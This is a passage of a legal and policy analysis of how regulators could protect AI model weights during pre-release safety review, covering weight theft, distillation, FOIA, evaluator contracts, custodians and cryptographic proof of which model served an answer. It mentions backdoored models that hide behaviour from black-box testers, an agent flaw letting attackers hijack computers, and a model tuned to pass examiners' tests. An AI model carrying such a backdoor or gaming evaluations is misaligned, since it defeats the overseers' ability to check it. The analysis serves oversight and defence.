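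Compression weakens this defence. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model about 16-fold and recovered nearly all of its performance after some retraining. They estimate that such methods could cut the time needed to steal a model over a monitored network from months to days. A traffic limit would also not stop an employee from carrying out a terabyte on a portable drive.

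### Why a regulator cannot redact a model

Officials can black out parts of an examination report, and suppliers in Europe can split a drug file in two. Weights are much harder to divide, because a model's abilities are spread across many numbers and nobody can reliably find and delete the ones that produce a dangerous skill. Engineers can trim some models, but a trimmed model may behave differently from the one the public uses, so a regulator could not rely on tests of it.

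Developers can also try to train a dangerous ability out of a model, a technique called unlearning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, current methods can be fragile and can affect the model's other abilities.

This makes any decision to release or share weights close to all-or-nothing. In the HSBC case, the judge could consider which parts of the monitor's report were harmless, which he could not have done with a model. Indivisibility can also protect the owner, because half a model may not run at all, whereas half an examination report still reveals many of a bank's secrets. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole.

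### How the secrets age

Bank information goes stale as borrowers repay their loans and managers leave. A drug manufacturing process can stay valuable for much longer. If it leaks, patents may still protect the manufacturer, and data exclusivity may delay generic versions. An AI developer whose model weights leak has fewer other protections. According to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, lawyers say companies are turning to trade secret lawsuits partly because AI has relatively little other intellectual property protection.

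Weights can lose their commercial value within months, so a thief who waited a year to sell a stolen model might find few buyers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best models with public weights. More recently, Mandel and colleagues report, a US government centre found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with public weights, trailed the American frontier by four months on cybersecurity tests.

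The danger from a leak can last longer. A model that can help someone attack a power company keeps that ability after customers have stopped paying for it, and nobody can recall leaked copies. The added danger shrinks once public models can do the same things or defenders have fixed the weaknesses the model could exploit, but nobody can know in advance when that will happen. A rule that opened files after a fixed number of years would therefore be much riskier for weights than for bank records.

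### Why money is a poor remedy

When a drug process leaks, the manufacturer is usually the main victim and most of its loss is financial. A court can estimate the lost sales, though perhaps only roughly, and order someone to compensate the manufacturer.

Suppose instead that a criminal uses stolen weights to shut down a hospital's computers. The patients have no contract with the developer or the regulator, and they may never learn which model the criminal used. If a patient dies, money cannot undo the harm, and the criminal may be abroad or unable to pay.

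Compensation for the developer, of the kind the Supreme Court discussed in *Monsanto*, would also be a poor measure of this harm. If the model was out of date by the time of the attack, the developer might have lost very little. A government that expected to pay only for the developer's loss would have too little reason to guard the file.

Leaked examination reports and drug files can also hurt outsiders. A leaked report could start a run on one bank that spreads to others, and a counterfeiter might use a stolen drug process to make unsafe tablets. But harm to outsiders is a much larger share of the risk when the weights of the most capable models leak.

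### A government that uses its copy

The regulator's own government might want to use the model. A bank supervisor can do little with an examination report except supervise the bank or help to punish wrongdoing. A government with a copy of the weights could use the model for intelligence, policing or military planning without paying for each use. It could also ignore the developer's terms and remove the safeguards.

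If the FDA used Calder's trials to approve a rival's drug, Calder would see the rival's product on the market. But an AI developer might never find out that a government was using a copy of its model, because the government could run the copy on its own computers without leaving any trace on the developer's. The government would also have a reason to keep the copy after the safety review, because the model would still be useful.

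### Are weights trade secrets?

Legal scholar Camilla Hrdy writes in *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) that weights can "potentially" be trade secrets. Unpublished weights seem to fit the general definition well, since they are valuable partly because rivals do not have them, and developers restrict access to them. Hrdy explains that courts defer greatly to precautions such as passwords, other cybersecurity measures and terms of use. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up trade secret protection for them.

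Weights fit FOIA's narrower definition of a trade secret less easily, because it covers only the production of goods, and a court might doubt that a chatbot's answers are goods. Weights that failed this test would probably still be confidential commercial information, so Exemption 4 should cover them either way.

Rivals may still discover a secret for themselves, as Larkfield's competitors could. A rival that trained its own model would get different weights but might match the original's abilities. The first developer's weights would then remain secret but be worth less. But *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that a company's control over the relevant data can make independent invention harder.

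Mandel and colleagues explain that how well the protection works in practice depends on what customers receive. The law lets someone who buys a device take it apart to learn how it works. Customers who use software on a company's servers can study its behaviour but can't take it apart, because they never receive the code. Closed models have the same advantage as long as everyone who holds the weights keeps them secret.

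### Copying a model from its answers

Rivals can also imitate a model by training a new one on its answers, which is called distillation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that this requires no break-in, and that enough queries can gradually reproduce much of a model's behaviour. In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six companies based in China had used distillation on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

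Lawyers disagree about whether distillation breaks trade secret law. Courts had not explicitly decided the question by June 2026, according to a newspaper article quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, a trade secret claim is very unlikely to succeed on the facts that AI companies have described, but the use of false identities might support a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

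*When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* takes the other side, arguing that the right to reverse engineer belongs to people who own a product, whereas a customer who queries a model has only a licence and has usually agreed not to use the answers to build a competitor. It also treats fake accounts as an improper way to acquire a secret. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes another argument, that distillation takes what the model has learned, which goes beyond studying a finished product.

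LawAI has the better argument about the weights, because a rival that distills a model never obtains them and learns from answers that the developer chose to sell. This leaves a gap in developers' protection. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing law is probably too weak to stop state-backed distillation on an industrial scale. The Center also reports that a House committee has unanimously approved a bill that would use export controls and sanctions against foreign companies that do this.

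Because of distillation, stealing a regulator's copy is only one of several ways for a rival to catch up. Brown and colleagues note that imitations typically perform significantly worse than the original, so the copy would still be worth stealing. Distillation could also make a leak harder to prove, because a rival with a suspiciously similar model could claim to have trained it on the original's answers. Brown and colleagues found that a hidden watermark in the weights is an effective way to trace a stolen copy and takes few resources to add, which would help if investigators could examine the rival's weights.

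### How well developers protect weights now

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but a skilled spy would try to leave no evidence. The report warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protecting weights from such attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

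Outsiders have since got past other protections. In April 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that a handful of people in a private online group had gained access to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, reportedly by guessing where it was located. Being able to use a model is different from having its weights, because a developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers.

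In October, criminals twice breached Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. The second attack came through an outside cloud provider that hosted some of the company's development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The hackers gained access to datasets and other AI-related data. A regulator that stored model weights would also have suppliers, and a weakness at any of them could expose the weights.

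### Does an examiner need the weights at all?

A supervisor can probably answer most questions about a model by running it or reading the developer's internal records. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send the model requests and read its answers. The developer can give them a version it has not trained to refuse requests, so that they see what the model can do. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word, and can let evaluators retrain the model on their own examples. White-box access lets them study and change the model's internal calculations.

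Evaluators who can only send requests to a model can miss serious problems. The model might have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone types a particular phrase, and evaluators could send millions of requests without finding the phrase. Charnock and colleagues think that deeper access makes such flaws easier to detect. Evaluators can get much of this access on site or through a controlled interface, though some risk remains because people with deep access may be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

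Weights would not help with many of a supervisor's other questions. To find out whether managers had ignored a warning, a regulator would need emails, test transcripts and the full internal evaluation reports. To check whether a developer protects its weights properly, it would need to look at the developer's buildings, staff and networks. For checking security in a mandatory scheme, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) proposes audits, in-person inspections and government penetration tests, none of which requires the government to hold a copy of the weights.

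A copy of the weights would be most useful when the regulator could not rely on the developer. The developer might refuse to cooperate, go bankrupt, or give evaluators a safer model than the one it sells. The regulator might also need to repeat a disputed test after the developer had withdrawn the model. It could prepare for some of these cases by requiring developers to preserve old models, with fingerprints to show that nobody had changed them, but a developer might still refuse to let anyone run them.

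## What confidentiality do AI developers get today when they give outsiders access?

AI developers let governments and private evaluators test models before release, but no public document shows a developer giving them a copy of its weights. The testers appear to use models that stay on the developer's systems, which is closer to in-place review than to custody. Contracts and general laws protect what the testers learn, and many of the contracts are secret.

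### The American order and its secret framework

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), attaches "appropriate" confidentiality and security requirements to its voluntary framework for pre-release access, but does not explain what is appropriate. It also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer would have to rely on its own agreement with the agencies and on general laws such as the Trade Secrets Act.

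The order leaves open whether the government gets the weights. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads it as giving the federal government a pre-release copy of the model. But the order mentions only "access", which agencies could also get through a connection to the developer's servers. According to Mondaq, the government was to work out the safeguards for weights and trade secrets when it implemented the order. In August, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, by an AI policy consultant (De Mooy, 2026), reported that the White House would keep the framework secret. The White House does not appear to have published it since.

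The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to qualify. The NSA protects government networks and spies on foreign ones, and a model good at finding software flaws could help with both. The order's protections include restrictions on use, but without the framework, the public cannot tell whether the NSA may use a model for anything except testing.

"Trusted partners" outside the government can also get a model early. The developer helps choose them, so it has some control over who sees the model. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have access and notes that the government has published no criteria for choosing them.

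The developer may not learn everything the government concludes about its model, because the tests are classified and agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". A bank, by contrast, receives its examination report. Participation is voluntary, but De Mooy thinks developers have probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. If so, they cannot easily insist on strict confidentiality terms.

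### What government testers have received

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. AISI got unreleased versions of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal guidance on biological misuse, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that watch for misuse. OpenAI does not mention giving weights to either body.

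This access was still sensitive. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack CAISI built worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, but until then CAISI's notes would have been useful to a criminal.

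CAISI's staff are federal employees, so the Trade Secrets Act applies to them. FOIA Exemption 4 should cover most of what developers give CAISI in confidence. Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that someone could take to court.

CAISI has also published some of its assessments. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing them, days after the President signed the June order. When an agency publishes nothing, developers have less to fear, but the public has little evidence of whether the testing works.

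### The European Union's confidentiality rule

The EU has put more of its terms in a public law. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task). It can request access through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording might be broad enough to cover weights, although the article does not mention them.

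Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects what the Commission learns, including trade secrets and other confidential business information. It binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, including outside experts. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it.

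If the Commission asked for a copy of the weights, a developer could argue that a copy was not strictly necessary because officials could test the model on the developer's servers. The deletion rule also suits weights better than the FDA's practice of keeping what companies submit.

Article 78 does not protect a trade secret where the EU's trade secrets directive permits disclosure, for instance to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. It also does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. Article 92 leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations to separate implementing rules. Those rules matter to developers because the Act does not specify where evaluators would work or who would hold any copies.

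### Secrecy clauses in two American laws

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industry and national defence, has a firmer secrecy clause than the executive order. Section 705 lets the President demand information from companies. If a company asks for confidential treatment, no person, including contractors as well as federal employees, may disclose the information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. But the clause does not limit how the government itself uses the information, and the President can lift the secrecy without the company's consent.

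The government has used section 705 to ask about weights, though not to obtain them. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo, says President Biden's 2023 order on AI appeared to rely on the section. The order required reports on who possessed the weights of powerful models, how developers protected them, and how the models performed in safety tests. President Trump revoked it in 2025. The memo gives September 2025 as the Act's expiry date, so a developer would need to check that Congress had renewed section 705 before relying on it. In August 2026, De Mooy still described the Act as a way to force companies to comply.

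California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish documents about how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removes, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

Developers must also report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, even if releasing them would be harmless. SB 53 does not require developers to hand over weights.

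| Arrangement | Where the model sits | Who may receive the information next | What can follow a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Not public | Trusted partners may get the model early; rules on other sharing are not public | Prosecution of federal employees; the agreements may add more |
| CAISI | Apparently on the developer's systems | Not public | Prosecution of federal employees |
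| UK AI Security Institute | Apparently on the developer's systems | Not public | A claim for breach of confidence |
| EU AI Act | On the developer's systems, if officials use an API | National authorities, and foreign regulators under confidentiality arrangements | Discipline of EU staff, or a claim for damages against the EU |
| Defense Production Act | The 2023 order asked only for reports | Anyone, if the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence | Up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine |
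| California's SB 53 | The state receives only reports | The governor, legislature, other state agencies and federal government | No penalty in SB 53 for the official responsible |

### What private evaluators sign

Confidentiality with private evaluators depends mainly on contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements for testing models before release. Under these terms, an evaluator may use confidential information only for its work for OpenAI and needs written approval before publishing. "Confidential information" includes the evaluator's own findings, the output of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator also needs OpenAI's permission to disclose what it agreed to withhold.

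In another excerpt, most duties of secrecy end after two years, but trade secrets are protected for as long as they remain secret. Unpublished weights would probably stay protected under this clause.

The evaluator may also disclose information when a court orders it to, if it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A private evaluator cannot claim the bank examination privilege, so someone suing OpenAI might get an evaluator's opinions more easily than a shareholder suing a bank could get an examiner's. But FOIA does not cover files that only a private organisation holds.

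### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The next month, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started receiving such access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

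Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It wants evaluators to see this information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions. Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

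In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

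METR was allowed to reveal that this had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they have to take on trust, but they cannot check the reasoning. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The assessors can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI says, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that assessors may see material including source code, training data and model checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) when their work requires it.

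Goodfire, which will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, probably comes closest to having the weights. But OpenAI provides a secure environment on its own site, so this is still in-place review.

Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, using OpenAI's devices. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve the staff and any requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will see the unpublished results.

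Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, let OpenAI redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

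Employees may also find it hard to speak to assessors privately. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

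### How these terms compare with a bank examiner's

| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the company gives access | The law requires it | Anthropic committed itself to it | OpenAI agreed to a limited assessment |
| What the public normally sees | Nothing | METR's results, after any redactions | The assessors' findings, after any redactions or delay |
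| Who can insist on secrecy | The agency | Anthropic, for some information | OpenAI, for its confidential information |
| What they can do about a serious problem | The agency can order the bank to fix it | Publish a conclusion | Publish a conclusion; Transluce can also go to the board's safety committee |

AI evaluators have to let the company check their reports for secrets, whereas a bank needs its supervisor's permission to show most outsiders its examination report. An AI company therefore has more control than a bank over what outsiders learn, and it could remove evidence that would embarrass it as well as evidence that would help a rival. Apollo's terms forbid redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, but a company could usually find a commercial reason too.

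Bank examiners don't need to publish, because their agency can order a bank to change what it is doing. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so it relies mainly on publication and persuasion, and redactions weaken both. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke it, but publication can still have some effect. NPR reports that METR's November assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI on its own.

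After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve could decide for itself to publish its records on the bank. If an AI company had a serious accident, however, an evaluator might still need the company's consent to release the evidence it had redacted.

### If an evaluator leaks a secret

Evaluators take their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives unreleased models animal codenames, such as "playful-panda". Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its output. METR also warns staff not to confirm that they lack access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models they can access. For a similar reason, the FDA refuses to confirm that unapproved applications exist.

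METR has had security incidents despite these precautions. It reported two in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public computer systems. METR believes no attacker reached sensitive information.

METR is due to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could carry an idea from one to the other without copying a document. OpenAI's protocol for assessors includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address much the same problem as the one-year job restriction on senior bank examiners.

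If an evaluator leaked a secret, the developer could end the evaluator's access and sue for breach of contract or misuse of a trade secret. Prosecutors could not normally use the Trade Secrets Act, but deliberate theft could fall under the Economic Espionage Act. Damages might cover little of the loss. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which is probably far less than the weights of a leading model are worth.

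## Which safeguards would work for model weights held by a regulator?

Suppose a US regulator wants access for 30 days to Heron, an unreleased model made by an invented company called Marlow. Heron's weights take up one terabyte. The regulator wants to know whether Heron could help someone attack a power grid, and whether Marlow's safeguards would prevent that. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already done something similar without a law requiring it. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), during an assessment that ran from 16 February to 16 March.

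Marlow could send the agency a copy of Heron, or examiners could test the model on Marlow's own systems. A third option is for a separate custodian to store a sealed copy and let examiners test it on the custodian's computers without taking it away. No such custodian appears to exist yet, but the drug master file suggests how one might work.

Courts have not applied most of the bank and drug rules to model weights, so the verdicts in this table are inferences from the rules' wording and how they have worked in those industries. Documents about Heron, such as Marlow's safety reports and the examiners' findings, are easier to protect than the weights.

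| Safeguard | Heron's weights | Papers about Heron |
|---|---|---|
| FOIA Exemption 4 (business information) | Carries over | Carries over |
| FOIA Exemption 8 (bank supervision) | Fails | Fails |
| Criminal penalties | Carry over with changes | Carry over with changes |
| Conditions that travel with the information | Fail | Carry over |
| Limits on the government's own use | Carry over with changes | Carry over with changes |
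| Drug master file | Carries over with changes | Carries over with changes |
| Non-waiver of legal privilege | Fails | Carries over with changes |
| Compensation | Fails | Carries over |
| Breach notice | Carries over with changes | Carries over |
| In-place review | Carries over with changes | Carries over |

### Could someone request the weights under FOIA?

FOIA covers Heron's weights only if they are an "agency record". The Supreme Court has held that an agency must have created or obtained the record and must control it when the request arrives. A copy on the agency's computers would probably qualify, although trial courts have disagreed about whether software is a record. Marlow could make the copy less likely to qualify through an agreement limiting what the agency can do with it, because courts consider how freely an agency can use and dispose of a record.

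If Heron stayed on Marlow's systems, a FOIA request almost certainly could not obtain the weights. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that research data held by a private group were not agency records, even though the government had funded the research and had a right to obtain the data. Weights held by the custodian are a harder case, because FOIA covers records that a contractor manages for an agency. Marlow would be safer if it hired the custodian itself, or if a statute gave the custodian an independent role.

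Exemption 4 would probably protect any copy that FOIA did reach. Marlow keeps Heron private, the regulator could give a written assurance of confidentiality, and the commercial harm from release would be obvious. Exemption 8 would not help, because it covers only agencies that regulate or supervise financial institutions.

Congress should still write a new protection for weights, because Exemption 4 protects commercial interests, and Heron could outlast them. If Marlow went bankrupt, a court might find that releasing the weights would no longer harm anyone's business, even though the weights could still help someone attack a power grid. The government could classify its copy, which would bring it under a separate exemption, but outside experts would then need security clearances to help test it.

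A statute that forbade the release of weights would solve this through Exemption 3. It would have to cite Exemption 3 and either leave the agency no discretion or set out what the agency must withhold. The 2016 harm rule would not apply, so nobody would have to prove in court how dangerous Heron was. The statute should cover only weights and details that would help someone steal or rebuild a model, because a clause as broad as Exemption 8 would also hide the regulator's own mistakes.

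Lawsuits need a separate rule because the bank examination privilege covers a supervisor's opinions, so it would not protect weights. Congress could bar litigants from demanding the regulator's copy without depriving them of evidence. A writer suing Marlow over copyright, for example, could still ask the court to make Marlow produce Heron under a protective order.

### Rules for the people who handle Heron

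An agency employee who copied Heron onto a drive and ran it at home might not break the Trade Secrets Act, because they would have disclosed nothing. The Act also would not cover the custodian's staff. Section 331(j) of the drug law is a better model, because it applies to everyone and covers personal use as well as disclosure. A version for AI should also make it a crime to copy weights without permission, so that prosecutors would not have to prove what the person did with them.

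Penalties would deter some employees but few foreign spies. The regulator would also need technical controls, such as requiring two people to give approval before anyone moves the weights.

The OCC's travelling conditions would work for the examiners' findings on Heron. Another agency could receive the report on condition that it kept the report secret, and a breach would expose one set of findings. If the agency received the weights on the same terms, a single hidden copy would break the condition, and nobody could prove there wasn't one. Congress should therefore forbid onward transfers of weights. An agency with a good reason to test Heron could send its experts to where the model is held, as foreign scientists visit the FDA to see trade secrets.

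Neither bank law nor drug law adequately limits the government's own use of company secrets. A rule like data exclusivity would not stop an intelligence agency from using Heron as a hacking tool. A statute could let the regulator run Heron only for tests in a written plan, and forbid its use for intelligence, policing or ordinary office work. It would also have to restrict what the regulator did with Heron's answers, since an agency that kept enough of them could use them to train a model that imitates Heron.

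The statute should require deletion on day 31 as well. Federal agencies may generally destroy records only under an approved schedule, so without an explicit rule the regulator might have to keep Heron for years.

If Marlow gave up a copy of its weights, it would need a limit on the government's use more than any other safeguard, but it could also trust that limit least. The limit is hard to enforce when the government has the only record of what it did. If the custodian or Marlow kept the record, Marlow could at least find out about a breach and go to court. But Congress could repeal the limit, and a President might claim emergency powers to override it.

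### Sealed files and legal advice

Under a master file, Marlow could deposit the weights and sign a letter naming the examiners, the tests and the 30-day period. When the period ended, the examiners would lose access and the file would stay sealed. The master file would need two changes to work for Heron. The first would be a way to give examiners access if Marlow refused to sign, such as an order from a judge or from a senior official outside the testing team.

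The regulator could also change the public list of files by keeping Heron's entry secret until the model's release, so that Marlow's rivals don't learn that a new model is coming.

A master file could also let customers rely on information they cannot see, which is its original purpose. If a hospital supplier built a product on Heron, Marlow could authorize the FDA to consult the examiners' findings when reviewing that product. The supplier would not have to learn how Marlow trained the model.

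Non-waiver rules would let Marlow show the regulator a lawyer's memo without losing the privilege in later lawsuits, but they would not protect the weights. Congress could copy section 1828(x) of the banking law and extend it to cover the AI regulator and any outside experts working for it.

### What Marlow could do after a leak

Marlow would have a reasonable claim for compensation under *Monsanto* if the government published its training methods after a statute had promised to keep them secret. The claim would be weaker if a hacker stole Heron from the agency, because the government would not have chosen to take anything and a court would probably not treat the theft as a taking. Congress could create a fund to pay Marlow anyway, but that would not help the victims of an attack.

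The bank agencies' promise to give notice of a breach within 72 hours is too slow for a file that a thief could copy in a couple of hours. The FDA's one-day limit for its foreign partners is better because it applies even to a suspected breach. An automatic alarm could alert Marlow within minutes, perhaps in time to cut the connection.

Warning only Marlow would achieve little once the weights were stolen. A bank that learns of a breach can change its passwords and fix the weaknesses described in a stolen file, but Marlow could not alter a stolen copy of Heron. The regulator would also need to warn possible targets of attacks using the model, such as power companies, so that they could strengthen their defences.

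### Three places to keep Heron for 30 days

In-place review works best against most of the seven threats because it does not create another copy of the weights. The ratings in this table are again inferences. They describe the risk to the weights that a 30-day review would add to the risks Marlow already faces, assuming that Congress has not yet passed any of the new protections.

| Threat | Copy held by the agency | Copy held by a separate custodian | Examination on Marlow's systems |
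|---|---|---|---|
| Public records request | Low: Exemption 4 probably applies, but the agency has to defend it | Low: FOIA may not reach the copy | Very low: the agency has no copy |
| Lawsuit | Medium: a litigant can seek the agency's copy | Medium: a litigant can subpoena the custodian | Very low: litigants can already sue Marlow for it |
| Rival | Medium: a leak could come from a second place | Medium: fewer people have access, but the copy is still valuable | Low: examiners may remember ideas but cannot easily take the file |
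| Another agency | High: officials can pass the copy on | Medium: the custodian can refuse without a legal order | Low: the other agency has to approach Marlow |
| Dishonest official | High: some staff control the computers that hold the file | Medium: an examiner would probably need help from the custodian's staff | Low: Marlow controls copying |
| Hacker | High: attackers have a second target | Medium to high: attackers have a second target, though it can stay offline between tests | Low: the examiners' accounts could still offer a way in |
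| Government's change of mind or purpose | High: the government already has a working model | Medium: a new law or order could open the file | Low to medium: the government would first have to demand a copy |

The custodian looks better than the agency in most rows because two organisations would have to fail or cooperate before someone could misuse the model. That advantage would shrink if the government appointed the custodian's managers or paid all its costs. A custodian that held sealed copies from every leading developer would also be a more attractive target than any one developer. Keeping the files offline would help, but examiners would still have to load Heron onto working computers for 30 days.

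None of these arrangements protects the examiners' notes. A hacker who read them might learn which requests got past Heron's safeguards and use those requests against the released model. The notes should stay on the secure system where the examiners do the testing, and any summary that leaves it should omit working attacks.

### What the regulator would give up

An agency with its own copy could test Heron without telling Marlow what it was looking for. It could also repeat a test after the 30 days if the law let it keep the copy. But it would need powerful computers, with at least 13 80-gigabyte chips just to hold one terabyte in memory. It would also need engineers who could make Heron run properly, and might end up depending on Marlow's.

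The examiners' test questions are secrets too. If the examiners ran their tests on Marlow's systems, the company could see the questions and train Heron to pass without making the model any safer. Marlow could also delay access or provide faulty tools. A law could require Marlow to set aside computers that its staff could not monitor during the tests, with logs that both sides could inspect afterwards if someone suspected theft. Marlow would have to accept a little more risk, because it could not watch for copying as closely.

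With a custodian, the examiners could keep their questions secret from Marlow and repeat a test later. But they would then depend on the custodian's competence, and Marlow might object that nobody had tested Heron with the software its customers would use.

Redactions are a separate problem that comes more from the terms of access than from where the model is held. In the spring review, METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. In November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A regulator with legal powers could examine Heron on Marlow's premises and still report everything to its superiors. Marlow might have a say in what the public saw, but it should not be able to edit the version of the report that officials used to decide whether to delay the release.

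### Is the model on show the one that customers get?

Marlow could show examiners a cautious version of Heron and sell a different one. Sending the agency a copy would not solve this, because Marlow could send it the cautious version too.

Examiners could record a digital fingerprint of the weights on the first day. After release, they could visit Marlow's data centre and check that the file there had the same fingerprint. A mismatch might be innocent, because changing even one weight changes the fingerprint completely, and developers often compress a model to run it more cheaply. A match would show that Marlow had the approved file, but customers might still be getting answers from another one.

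A cryptographic proof can show that a particular weights file produced a particular answer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) describes how to tie a model's test results to a fingerprint of its weights, so that others can later check whether the same weights produced an answer. Most chatbots use a type of model called a transformer, and the demonstration included only small ones.

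Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a newer prototype that works on a much larger model. A company using it first commits to a particular model and then proves that this model produced a given response. The company cannot later swap the model without failing the check, and the proof does not reveal the weights.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model with public weights. The commitment took about 39 minutes to prepare and was enough for roughly 16 million requests. One chip could then prove about 110 tokens, or pieces of words, per second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check.

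Running the model this way took about 72 times as much computing per chip as running it normally, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load. At that rate it would be impractical for Marlow to prove every answer, but examiners would need only a sample. If Marlow secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, examiners who checked 300 answers at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one substitution. At FlashProve's reported speed, one chip could prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 47 minutes. Heron is a bigger model, so it would probably take longer.

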